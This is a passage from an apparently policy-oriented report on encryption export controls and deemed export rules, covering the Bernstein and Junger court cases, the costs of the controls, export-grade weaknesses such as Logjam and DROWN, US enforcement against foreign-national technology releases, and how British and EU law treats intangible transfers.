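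A licensing system for speech can survive a constitutional challenge if it has the strict safeguards set out by the Supreme Court in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). These include a short, fixed deadline and prompt review by a court. The encryption rules had neither. The bureau had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Internal appeals only had to finish "within a reasonable time", and applicants could not go to court afterwards.

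The holding was narrower than its reputation suggests. Fletcher did not decide whether object code was speech, and she said that much software is surely not expressive. She objected to the licensing process but left open whether a system with clear standards, deadlines and court review would be constitutional. The government also had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would cause direct and immediate harm to national security, one of the few recognized grounds for a prior restraint.

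In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas, but thought that most people who received encryption code wanted to use it and could not read it. Exporting it was, in his view, closer to handing someone a tool than to making a speech. He thought Bernstein could argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him, but could not have them struck down for everyone. Nelson and Fletcher disagreed partly about how commonly people use source code to communicate. The record favored Fletcher on this question, because Bernstein had submitted expert evidence and the government had offered none. Judge Myron Bright joined her opinion but thought Nelson's point about function was valid, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

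### The January 2000 rule

The White House announced a new encryption policy on September 16, 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect on January 14, 2000. The main change was a much wider License Exception ENC. After a technical review, a company could export encryption products of any key length to individuals, businesses and other nongovernment users. The company could start exporting 30 days after filing a complete request for review unless the bureau told it otherwise.

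Sales to foreign governments still required a license, except for "retail" products, which companies could sell to any user. This category included software sold in shops and free downloads, if customers could install it without much help and could not easily change the encryption. High-end network equipment did not qualify. Companies could send encryption to their own foreign subsidiaries without a review, but any resulting product needed a review before it left the company. The seven countries the United States then listed as supporters of terrorism (Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria) remained off limits.

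The rules now depended mainly on whether the user was a government, whereas much had previously depended on whether a product used 40-bit or 56-bit keys. For products that still needed screening, a download host no longer had to block everyone abroad. It had to check that a foreign address did not belong to a government, for example by looking for endings such as ".gov", ".gouv" or ".mil", and downloaders had to confirm that the software was not for government use.

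The bureau dropped all screening for publicly available source code. Anyone could post such code without review if they emailed the bureau its web address, or sent a copy, by the time of posting. This applied to copyrighted code too, but code whose users had to pay royalties on commercial products fell under a separate provision with a similar notice requirement. Authors still could not knowingly send code to the seven countries, but posting it where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly sending it there.

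The Bureau of Export Administration relaxed the rules a second time in October 2000. Its *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the 30-day wait and the distinction between government and other users for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan, Australia and Switzerland.

### What the courts settled

The new rules were issued while the courts were still reviewing the old ones. The Ninth Circuit had agreed to rehear *Bernstein* before a larger panel and withdrawn its May 1999 opinion, which was therefore no longer binding precedent. On April 11, 2000, it sent the case back to the district court because the regulations had changed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Bernstein filed a new complaint arguing that the revised rules were still too burdensome. He lost in the district court in 2003.

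A week before the Ninth Circuit's order, another appeals court ruled in a similar case. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In 1997 Commerce officials told him that four of his five programs were subject to the encryption controls. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but he would need a license for the electronic version if it included controlled software. Junger sued without applying for one. The district court ruled against him, reasoning that people mostly export encryption code for what it does.

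The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) reversed that decision on April 4. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects such code even though it also makes a computer work. He said courts should consider what the code can do later, when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The government would then have to show that the harms were real and that the rule would reduce them "in a direct and material way". This test is more demanding than Richey's in *Karn*, which accepted the president's judgment without asking for evidence. But Martin also said that national security could outweigh the interest in free speech, and that the record did not show whether it did so here. He sent the case back for the district court to consider the new rules, starting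 with whether Junger could challenge them as a whole.

*Junger* was therefore the only one of the three appellate opinions to leave a binding ruling on speech, and it binds only the federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. It held that source code can be protected speech, but the government may still regulate such speech if it has good enough reasons. No final appellate judgment in any of the three cases struck down the encryption controls. The courts also never decided whether object code is speech, which matters for later disputes over files that people run but do not read, including AI model weights.

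In 2021 BIS loosened the rules further by dropping the email notice for most publicly available encryption source code, which now falls outside the EAR once published. Authors must still notify BIS if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", broadly meaning proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognized standards body has adopted. A student posting a newly invented cipher, as Bernstein wanted to do, might therefore still have to email BIS, but would not have to wait for permission.

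## What the encryption controls achieved and what they cost

The court cases left open whether the encryption controls had worked. A National Academies committee took up the question in 1996 and, after talking to senior officials, concluded that the controls were mainly meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. Intelligence officials already accepted that encryption would reduce what they could intercept in the long run. The controls could therefore have succeeded by delaying strong encryption, even though it did eventually spread.

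### How long a short key protected a message

There are about 72 quadrillion possible 56-bit keys, compared with 1.1 trillion 40-bit ones. How much protection a key gives depends on how fast an attacker can test the possibilities. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine for breaking DES, the 56-bit government standard. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), the machine tested an average of 88.8 billion keys a second. At that rate, trying every 40-bit key would take about 12 seconds and trying every 56-bit key about nine and a half days. Trying every 128-bit key would take more than 100 billion billion years.

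Attackers could break 40-bit encryption, the strength Netscape used in the exportable version of its web browser, without such a machine. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, recovered a made-up name and address from a recorded Netscape session. His search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. Another team had found the same key two hours earlier. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke Netscape's 40-bit encryption in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer. The computer's maker put the cost at $584 a session, while Netscape had estimated at least $10,000.

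Officials maintained, however, that 56-bit keys were hard to break in practice. In 1997 the NSA's deputy director told a House committee that a $3 million supercomputer would need 7,000 years to break one message with a 64-bit key. The next year a Justice Department official testified that breaking a single 56-bit message had taken 14,000 computers more than four months, and that the FBI did not have such resources.

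EFF built its machine to rebut these claims. It used an ordinary personal computer to control about 1,500 custom chips, on a project budget of about $210,000. Fewer than ten people worked on it, none of them full time. In July 1998 the machine won a public code-breaking contest in 56 hours, finding the key after testing about a quarter of the possibilities, which was somewhat lucky. The previous winners, who had pooled computers over the internet, took 39 days and had to search 85 percent of the keys, as Diffie (1998) noted. In January 1999 the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers together solved another challenge in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*.

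Diffie said in EFF's press release that a small machine mattered more than the internet efforts, because a vast public collaboration can't be hidden and so couldn't be used to attack real secrets. When the machine won its first contest, companies were still promising key recovery products in return for permission to export 56-bit encryption.

The officials had a point about volume. If one such machine could test keys for any cipher at this speed, it would recover about five million 40-bit keys a year but only about 78 56-bit keys. An agency that sifts large amounts of traffic could therefore read far less of it if the world moved from 40 to 56 bits. A 56-bit key would still not protect a valuable secret, because a rival company or a foreign government could afford to attack that one message.

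EFF published the machine's design only as a printed book, because posting it online might have been a crime under the export rules. It also expected that the rules might stop it from letting foreign researchers use the machine over the internet, although those researchers were free to build their own from the book.

### What a count of foreign products can show

Critics of the controls argued that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere, and tried to prove it by counting foreign products. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, updated a survey that Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had started in 1993. They searched the web, trade magazines and buyers' guides, and posted requests on mailing lists and newsgroups. They found 805 products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than the survey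 had listed in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers that allow longer keys than DES.

Hoffman and colleagues, who had bought or downloaded a number of the foreign products over the years, judged them to be about as good as American ones on average. But Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied against the controls, helped fund the study, and two of the five researchers worked for a security software company.

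*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise when governments were considering whether to require "backdoors" for the police. The products came from submissions by readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter and from searches of Wikipedia, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub. The survey listed 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States, and 44 percent of the foreign ones were free. Some projects could easily change countries. After the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, other people continued it in France, Germany and Tanzania.

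Both counts are minimums and poor measures of availability. The number of foreign products fell from 805 to 546 between the surveys, although encryption had become much easier to get. Schneier and colleagues attributed the fall to the internet, which lets people everywhere use the same product. Nobody knows how many products foreign companies would have made, or how many people would have used American ones, without export controls. The 1999 survey therefore could not show that the controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption, although Schneier and colleagues wrote that it had.

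A product's label is also a poor guide to its quality. The National Academies committee read brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products that Trusted Information Systems had listed. One British product accepted a one-character password, and an Israeli one let users set a minimum key length of zero. Trusted Information Systems had obtained working copies of fewer than 10 percent of the products on its list. American products could be just as bad. A magazine reviewer with ordinary programming tools and no training in cryptography took less than two hours to open protected files from four of eight popular American programs.

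The surveys show that a determined foreign buyer could get encryption elsewhere, but not how many people did. Counts of available AI models have the same limitation, since they don't measure which models people use.

### The case that the controls bought time

The National Academies committee thought the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. Most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, word processor or email software rather than seeking out a separate security program. The United States accounted for over half of world sales of information technology, and few foreign companies offered general-purpose software with encryption built in. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found none. So when American companies left strong encryption out of their exports, most foreign customers went without it.

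On this view, the government's pursuit of Phil Zimmermann made more sense than it seemed at the time. The committee reasoned that two copies of PGP abroad posed no plausible threat to national security, but 20 million might. Cryptographers had mocked the decision to let Karn export a book of code but not the same code on disk, asking whether officials thought terrorists couldn't type. The committee replied that denying an adversary a capability usually depends on several obstacles, none sufficient alone.

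The controls did little to hinder major powers, which used their own practically unbreakable encryption. Companies also had legal ways around the rules. An American firm could sell a program without encryption to a foreign firm, which could then add encryption and resell it. RSA Data Security, an American encryption company, announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund Chinese government scientists developing encryption software.

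Low use of encryption abroad is also hard to credit to the controls, because most Americans did not use it either, although they could legally buy encryption of any strength. The committee concluded that the export controls and a lack of interest in security had probably both contributed, but it could not say how much each had.

There is also no public measure of how much the delay helped intelligence agencies. Supporters of the controls pointed out that a significant share of the traffic intercepted worldwide was unencrypted, but the value of reading it was secret. According to EFF, committee members received security clearances to examine the government's case. They still recommended loosening the controls gradually, starting with exports of DES, and promoting wider use of encryption. They could have believed that the delay had been useful and still given this advice, because they expected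 demand for encryption to surge, and the harm from holding it back would grow with demand.

There is stronger evidence that the controls helped the government monitor the industry. A company that wanted to export had to explain its product to the government and sometimes handed over source code. Foreign companies did not have to do this. The committee warned that if the controls drove customers to foreign suppliers, the United States would know less about the encryption in use around the world and have less influence over it.

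### Estimates of lost sales

In 1993 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said that export controls on encryption put $6 billion to $9 billion of American companies' revenue at risk. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that the administration's encryption policy would cost at least $35 billion over five years, according to a newspaper report relayed in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly 1998). The institute's upper estimate was $96 billion, or $140 billion including a key escrow system, according to *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh 1998). But a survey cited by another trade group found only $160 million in known losses for 1993.

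The National Academies committee could not estimate, even to within a factor of 100, how large a market the controls affected. It was confident only that the market was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year. One difficulty is that many lost sales go unrecorded. A foreign customer who expects a licensing delay may never ask an American company for a bid, and one who does ask may choose a foreign product because it is cheaper.

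It is also unclear how much of a lost sale to count. Lotus Notes, a program that office workers used to collaborate, could not have competed without encryption, but customers didn't buy it for the encryption. The large estimates count the full price of every such program, while the small ones count only specialized security products. Even an accurate total of lost sales would overstate the damage to the whole economy. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explains that the economic cost is the lost gains from trade, which usually amount to a fraction of the lost sales.

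The government's own figures understated how restrictive the controls were. Officials told the committee that they approved nearly all applications to export encryption products. Companies replied that they did not apply when officials had informally told them to expect a refusal.

Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a US government advisory panel that Hoffman and colleagues quoted. Encryption brought in 10 percent or less of its revenue, so American companies had lost ground in a business much larger than encryption. The case doesn't show how well Brokat would have done if American rivals had been free to sell strong encryption.

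### Weaker security at home

The controls did not limit what companies could sell inside the United States, but they affected Americans anyway. Making and supporting two versions of a program is expensive, so companies often sold the exportable version to everyone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration deliberately used export rules to influence what Americans could buy.

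Netscape made two versions of its browser. Americans could buy the strong one in a box, but most downloaded the weaker one because it was more convenient. Microsoft received permission to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not. Users' tendency to keep the encryption they were given made the controls effective abroad, but it also weakened security at home. The FBI told the committee that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products in the United States.

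The controls also interfered with security tools that the government did not want to restrict. Kerberos, a system that verifies the identity of network users, also included a small amount of code for keeping messages secret, so most sites that distributed it removed all of its cryptographic code, including the part that verified identities. In another case, an American company waited more than a year for permission to use its own encryption software to communicate with its foreign offices, although officials had told it that approval would be routine.

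### Weak modes that outlived the rules

When a browser connects to a secure website, they first agree on an encryption method and then exchange numbers to create a shared key. Software companies had built in weak "export-grade" methods to satisfy the American rules. The 1992 arrangement for mass-market software, for example, limited the numbers used in public-key exchange to 512 bits. These numbers are longer than a 40-bit key because an attacker solves a mathematical problem instead of trying every value. After the government relaxed the rules in 2000, many servers still accepted the weak methods.

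In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited this. In both, an attacker who can intercept the connection alters its opening messages so that the two computers use export-grade key exchange, even though both support something stronger. The attacker then breaks the weak exchange and can read or change the traffic. According to the security blog Darknet, FREAK relied on errors in how particular programs handled RSA, one method of exchanging keys. Logjam targeted another method, Diffie-Hellman, and relied on a flaw in TLS, the standard protocol for secure web connections.

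When researchers announced the Logjam attack, 8.4 percent of the million most popular web domains that offered secure connections were vulnerable, according to Security Affairs' *A large number of websites and web services affected by the LogJam*. Diffie-Hellman requires both computers to use the same set of public parameters, called a group. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that 82 percent of the vulnerable servers shared a single 512-bit group. After a week of calculations for that group, they needed about a minute to break any connection that used it. They could therefore compromise connections to 7 percent of the top million sites. Browser makers responded by rejecting short groups.

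The DROWN attack, disclosed in 2016, exploited the fact that some servers still accepted SSLv2, a 1990s protocol that included 40-bit export ciphers. It worked even if the visitor's browser no longer supported either. An attacker could record a modern connection, send the server a series of SSLv2 requests, and use the responses to decrypt the recording. A website that didn't accept SSLv2 could still be at risk if it shared an RSA key with an old mail server that did.

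## Sharing technology with foreign nationals at home: deemed exports since 1994

The encryption rules of 1996 placed few limits on what programmers could show foreign colleagues inside the United States, but the Commerce Department had tightened its rules for other controlled technology in 1994. Before then, it treated a conversation inside the country as an export only if the speaker knew or intended that the information would go abroad. The 1994 rule dropped that condition. A company that needs a license to mail a design to China now usually needs one to show it to a Chinese engineer in its own office.

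### Whose nationality counts

The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US person, including foreign companies, foreign governments and international organizations. The rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum. An engineer on a temporary work visa is a foreign person no matter how long she has lived in the country.

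The rule does not cover object code, so a foreign employee can run a controlled program at work without a license, but her employer may need one before she reads or edits the source code.

The current test, in *15 CFR 734.13* of the Code of Federal Regulations, depends only on the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An older version, reproduced in the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*, referred to the person's "home country or countries", which left it unclear how to treat dual citizens.

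Suppose an engineer was born in China as a Chinese citizen, later became a Canadian citizen, and now works in Ohio on a temporary visa for the maker of the precision milling machine described earlier. Under the EAR, his most recent citizenship determines whether a license is needed, so his employer looks up Canada on the Country Chart. The know-how behind the machine needs no license for Canada, so the employer can teach it to him. The employer would need a license to teach it to a colleague who is still a Chinese citizen.

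If the company also makes parts for missiles, the ITAR treat the same man differently. Under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, releasing technical data to him is an export to every country where he "has held or holds citizenship", or where he is now a permanent resident. Showing him the missile drawings is therefore an export to China as well as Canada, even if he has given up his Chinese citizenship. The State Department's policy is to refuse exports of military data to China.

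The State Department's regulation refers to citizenship, so someone born in China to Canadian parents would count only as Canadian if they never became a Chinese citizen. Some universities nevertheless tell their staff that the department looks at country of birth.

The EAR classifies a foreign national by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese citizen who becomes a permanent resident of Canada therefore counts as Canadian, and the same rule treats a Canadian who later becomes a permanent resident of China as Chinese. The test is easy to apply but is a poor guide to a person's loyalties.

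### What counts as a release

*15 CFR § 734.2* (2014) counted as releases both conversations and the application "to situations abroad" of personal knowledge or technical experience gained in the United States. Read literally, this extended export controls to an engineer's own knowledge whenever she took a job overseas.

In June 2016 BIS rewrote the definition of release and dropped the provision on personal experience. An inspection now counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code to the foreign person. BIS also explained that theoretical or potential access is not a release.

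The distinction between being able to open a file and actually opening it matters most for computer networks. Suppose a company keeps thousands of controlled drawings on a shared drive that a foreign employee could open but never does. Under the 2016 rule, the company has not released them to her. If she opens one drawing, only that drawing has been released. A company that relies on this distinction needs logs showing which files people opened, and many small companies don't keep them. Blocking access to the drawings is usually safer.

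### Disputes over birthplace and laboratory equipment

Auditors criticized the rule as too weak almost from the beginning. In 2002 GAO reported that the Commerce Department attached security conditions to almost every deemed export license but had no program to check whether employers followed them. It also found that the department ignored thousands of immigration applications from foreigners already in the country who might be seeking work in high-technology industries.

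In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general proposed tightening the rule, partly by considering a person's country of birth, because someone born in a country under strict controls could become a citizen of a friendlier one and gain access to technology that the United States would not send to their birth country. Critics replied that the change would treat naturalized Canadians or Britons as permanent suspects.

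The other proposal concerned "use" technology, the know-how for using a controlled machine. BIS read the definition as requiring information for all six activities: installing, operating, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing the machine. Under this reading, a foreign student who learned only how to operate a controlled instrument had not received "use" technology. BIS wanted foreign researchers to be able to run equipment without learning enough to copy it. The inspector general objected that training someone to operate a machine often conveys controlled information, and that government officials disagreed about what the definition meant.

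If any one of the six activities had been enough, many university and government laboratories would have needed licenses for foreign staff or had to keep them away from the equipment. BIS asked for public comments in 2005, and companies and universities raised many concerns. In May 2006 it withdrew both ideas, keeping citizenship as the test and confirming that "use" technology must cover all six activities.

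The clarification did not end the confusion. According to GAO's 2011 report, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, employed foreign scientists in new high-security laboratories and had assumed that its work was exempt as fundamental research. After a Commerce Department presentation on the definition raised doubts, NIH asked for advice, and the department told it to apply for licenses. NIH filed 37 applications over 17 months. The department approved 28, returned nine without action, and then told NIH orally that it did not need any of the licenses, although the definition had not changed in that time.

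NIH's mistake was understandable because the results of fundamental research are outside the EAR, but controlled technology used in the research may not be. A laboratory can therefore be free to publish all its findings and still need a license to show a foreign student the design of its equipment.

After withdrawing the proposals, the Commerce Department turned to an outside panel, the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, which reported in December 2007. The members accepted that the controls could keep advanced civilian technology from foreign militaries and terrorists. But they thought the controls imposed burdens that foreign competitors did not face, at a time when 65 percent of American manufacturers reported shortages of qualified workers. They concluded that the system no longer served its purpose and recommended a simpler one, with fewer controlled technologies and less paperwork for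 trusted employers. They also wanted officials to consider a person's wider national ties, including birthplace and past residence, not just their latest passport. The recommendations reflected both the employers' wish for a shorter list and the inspector general's doubts about relying on citizenship. BIS did not adopt them as a whole.

### Who gets the licenses

Deemed exports accounted for 40 percent of the 777 licenses BIS approved for China in fiscal 2002. From fiscal 2004 to 2009, according to GAO, the Commerce Department approved the release of technology to about 4,000 foreign nationals. One country, which GAO did not name, accounted for 55 percent of them. Computers, telecommunications and information security, and electronics made up 83 percent of the licensed technology, and the shares changed little from year to year. Materials processing accounted for 6 percent and lasers and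 sensors for 1 percent.

Refusals are rare. In 2020 BIS denied three of 482 licenses to release technology to Chinese nationals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022). By comparison, it denied 580 of the 37,943 applications of all kinds that it processed in fiscal 2023, or about 2 percent, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. Licensing can restrict access even when few applications are denied, because employers may not apply if they expect a refusal, and officials can attach conditions to an approval. GAO found conditions that barred foreign employees from using powerful computers unmonitored, helping to design computers above a set speed, or seeing data on advanced microprocessors. Defense Department officials said they would not have supported many of the applications without such conditions.

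GAO's auditors thought too few employers were applying for deemed export licenses. Between fiscal 2004 and 2009, the government approved about 1.05 million skilled-worker visas in technical fields for people from 13 "countries of concern", while the Commerce Department licensed technology releases to about 3,200 people from the same countries.

The gap is weaker evidence of violations than it looks, because many engineers work with technology that is not on the control list, or that is listed but needs no license for their country. A license exception also covered some releases to nationals of three of the 13 countries. GAO's figures suggest that nationality matters a great deal, with about one licensed person for every 1,800 visas for one country and about one for every 70 for another. Commerce officials added that only 0.3 percent of ordinary exports needed a license, about the same as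 the ratio of licenses to visas. GAO replied, reasonably, that there was no reason to expect the two ratios to match. Nobody had sampled the visa holders to see how many needed licenses, so neither side could say how many employers were breaking the rule.

### Roth and the fines

Penalties have been modest. From fiscal 2004 to 2009 the Commerce Department fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for releasing technology to nationals of 25 countries, and the largest fine was $560,000. Officials told GAO that criminal cases were hard to bring because prosecutors had to prove that the employer broke the law willfully.

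The best-known prosecution, though brought under the ITAR, shows what such proof can look like. John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project that used plasma devices to control small drones. He gave two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, access to the project's technical data, and took project material on a trip to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

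On appeal, Roth argued that the government had to prove he knew the data were on the Munitions List. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the Sixth Circuit held that he only had to know his conduct was illegal. There was good evidence that he did, because the university's export control officer had warned him. The case suggests that a compliance office can make a prosecution possible even when it fails to prevent the violation. It also means that someone who has never heard of the rules is hard to convict.

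Companies usually settle. In 2014 Intevac, a California equipment maker, agreed to pay $115,000 to settle BIS's allegation that it had released controlled technology to a Russian employee without a license. In 2024 Precision Castparts, which makes aircraft components, reached a $3 million settlement with the State Department over technical data it had released to foreign employees. Cases like these are a small part of enforcement. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* lists 53 completed administrative actions with $108 million in civil penalties and describes none of them as a deemed export.

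### The law against citizenship discrimination

Employers generally cannot legally avoid the deemed export rules by hiring only US citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from rejecting citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents because of their citizenship or immigration status, except where another law, a regulation or a government contract requires a citizen. The EAR take their list of protected people from the same act, so everyone protected from citizenship discrimination can also receive controlled technology without a license.

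The conflict arises because managers often believe that export rules require them to hire American citizens. Employers also have to find out a new employee's nationality to know whether they need a license, but the act forbids them to demand particular documents from protected workers when checking their right to work. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that it had combined its export compliance check with its right-to-work check and unnecessarily asked permanent residents for foreign passports. The department advises employers to keep the two checks separate.

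That year it also sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had refused to consider refugees and people with asylum for jobs and had wrongly blamed the export rules. SpaceX denied this, and the department dropped the case in 2025 without a ruling on whether the company had discriminated.

People on temporary work visas have less protection. An employer can generally reject them because of their immigration status instead of applying for a license, so refusing to hire them is the easiest way to comply. But rejecting applicants because they were born in China may violate the separate ban on national-origin discrimination. If BIS had adopted the inspector general's birthplace test, export rules would have required employers to ask where people were born, which discrimination law discourages.

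### Whether anyone can police it

Critics object that a release leaves nothing for an inspector to find, since an engineer who has learned a process can take that knowledge home. The government has also rarely looked for violations, even where it could. In fiscal 2001 the Commerce Department screened about 54,000 visa applications for possible deemed exports and referred about 160 cases for follow-up. In fiscal 2009 it screened 150 applications and referred one. Officials said that working from intelligence leads produced better investigations, but gave GAO no evidence of this. The department started a program to check compliance with license conditions in fiscal 2006 and dropped it after fiscal 2007, although it still warned employers in their licenses that it would monitor them.

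Defenders of the rule reply that it works mainly by changing what employers do. Since 2011, employers petitioning for many work visas have had to certify whether the job requires an export license, so the company has to consider the question before the engineer arrives. A false answer can also be easier to prosecute than an undocumented conversation. NIH applied for dozens of licenses based on a presentation and some informal advice, and General Motors collected passports it had no right to demand. Both did more than the export rules required, which suggests that employers do not ignore them.

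This evidence comes from large organizations with lawyers. GAO interviewed officials and employers in Boston, Los Angeles and San Francisco, and most said that many small and medium-sized companies had not heard of the requirement. The San Francisco area had close to 500 biotechnology companies. In 2007 the Commerce Department planned to reach about 300 companies and universities, but its budget and staff shrank and it reached about 11 percent of them. The rule probably changes conduct most at employers that already have ways to protect their secrets, and least at start-ups with valuable technology and no compliance staff.

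Officials have also argued that companies would protect valuable know-how even without a license requirement. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and the related technology, but excluded deemed exports, so American companies could share the restricted technology without a license with Chinese nationals they employed in the United States. BIS and the other agencies thought that requiring licenses could damage American innovation. Corson's panel had similarly preferred staying ahead to keeping secrets.

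Arthur Scott (2023), an assistant inspector general at the Commerce Department, objected in *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports from 15 C.F.R. § 742.6(a)(6)* that BIS relied partly on companies' internal controls but never tested them. In a later audit, his office accepted the exclusion but again asked for a plan to reduce the risk of leaks. According to *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS had declined to write one, apparently because it considered company controls and its own outreach sufficient.

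Companies lose money when their secrets leak, as BIS points out, but their interests differ from the government's. A company wants to keep a process from competitors, and it shares that process with the skilled engineers it hires to work on it. If one of them later takes it to a foreign weapons program that sells nothing commercially, the company may lose little.

The government has since applied the rule selectively. In 2024 BIS included "a limited number of deemed export requirements" in new controls on quantum computing, aerospace and chip technology. In June 2026 an order applied the rule to AI models.

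## Emails, downloads and technical help under other governments' laws, 2000 to 2026

Other governments also had to extend laws written for goods to cover emails, downloads and advice, but most did not copy the American deemed export rule. Their controls usually depend more on where information is going or how it will be used than on the nationality of a colleague who receives it in the same office.

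### Britain after the Scott inquiry

British export controls long rested on a 1939 law, passed as a temporary emergency measure, that gave ministers power over goods. In 1992 the trial of executives from Matrix Churchill, a machine tool company that had sold equipment to Iraq, collapsed, and the government asked a senior judge, Sir Richard Scott, to investigate. According to the Department of Trade and Industry's *Export Control Act 2002* (2002), the official notes on the law that followed, Scott's 1996 report criticized the lack of parliamentary scrutiny of orders made under the 1939 law and that law's failure to state the purpose of export controls.

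The 2002 act dealt with both complaints and extended ministers' powers beyond goods to transfers of technology by any means, including email, fax and speech. The power covers transfers from Britain to another country and transfers by British people abroad. It also covers a conversation between two people in Britain if there is reason to believe the technology may be used overseas. The power depends on where the technology will end up, whereas American employers have to check the listener's nationality.

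Ministers used only part of this power. The order that put the controls into effect on May 1, 2004, concentrated on electronic transfers of military technology and on transfers, by any means, of technology related to weapons of mass destruction. British guidance also covers live or recorded presentations that show controlled technology to viewers abroad, according to the law firm Fieldfisher's *Updated UK guidance on export controls*. Whether the sender of an email needs a license depends on where the intended recipient is.

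The act also covers technical assistance, meaning services connected with developing, producing or using goods or technology. A British company that repairs equipment for a foreign weapons program may need permission even if it sends no parts or documents and a foreign employee does the work.

Ministers may restrict certain activities, such as making information generally available to the public, only if the restriction is necessary and no broader than it needs to be. But the minister who wants the restriction decides whether it is necessary, so this safeguard is weaker than the protection American courts give speakers against prior restraints.

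### What counts as sending in the European Union

The European Union (2000) added "transmission of software or technology by electronic media, fax or telephone" to its definition of an export. A phone call counted only if the caller read out the relevant part of a document or described it closely enough to have much the same effect, so an engineer who explained a process over the phone from memory arguably needed no license.

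National officials spent years discussing what the words meant. The Council of the European Union's *Export controls on transfers of software and technology by intangible means* (2005) recorded that they had not settled whether posting a file on a company's internal network was a "transmission". If it was, a company whose foreign staff could open the file immediately would need a license before saving it. If each user needed individual permission, the company would not need the license until it granted that permission. An employee who opened her company's files on a business trip abroad would be exporting them to the country she was visiting, even if she showed them to nobody.

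The license application form had a box for quantity but no option for "unlimited", so officials suggested that companies leave the box blank or enter a nominal number. For the value, exporters could estimate what the customer was likely to spend.

The European Union's current law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), counts "making available in an electronic form" to people outside the EU as an export. On this wording, a company can export a drawing by giving a foreign customer access to it, even if the customer never opens it. BIS, by contrast, has said since 2016 that theoretical access is not a release. The regulation also covers technology that someone describes over a voice link, and that provision does not mention a document.

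The regulation does not settle how to treat cloud storage. Its preamble suggests general licenses or "harmonised interpretations" for uploads to a cloud, to spare companies paperwork, but leaves the details for later. In *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bromley and Maletta (2018) found that member states treated cloud storage differently under the previous regulation. If a company stored a controlled drawing on a server in Singapore that only its staff in Europe could open, Germany counted the upload itself as an export. In Britain, then still a member, only access by someone abroad mattered. The Netherlands also looked at who could open the file, but only if the server was secure, which meant at least end-to-end encryption. British officials thought companies using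 such encryption still had to comply with the controls.

In October 2025 the industry group DIGITALEUROPE was still asking for common guidance. Its *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025) said that governments read the definition of an export differently and that this added costs for European companies. Governments also disagree about software that customers use on a provider's server without downloading it, according to WorldECR's *Cloud-based spyware poses export control challenge, experts warn* (2025), which reported on a later SIPRI analysis. People use hosted AI models the same way. From July to October 15, 2026, the European Commission held a public consultation on whether the regulation was still fit for purpose.

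Under the EU's rule on technical assistance, a company that helps a foreign customer with a listed item needs a license if officials have told it that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. If the company already knows of such a use, it has to notify the authorities, who decide whether it needs a license. The rule also covers help given inside the EU to a visitor who lives elsewhere, so it applies to some conversations that American law would treat as deemed exports, but the EU test is where the visitor lives.

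### Foreign students and a bird flu paper

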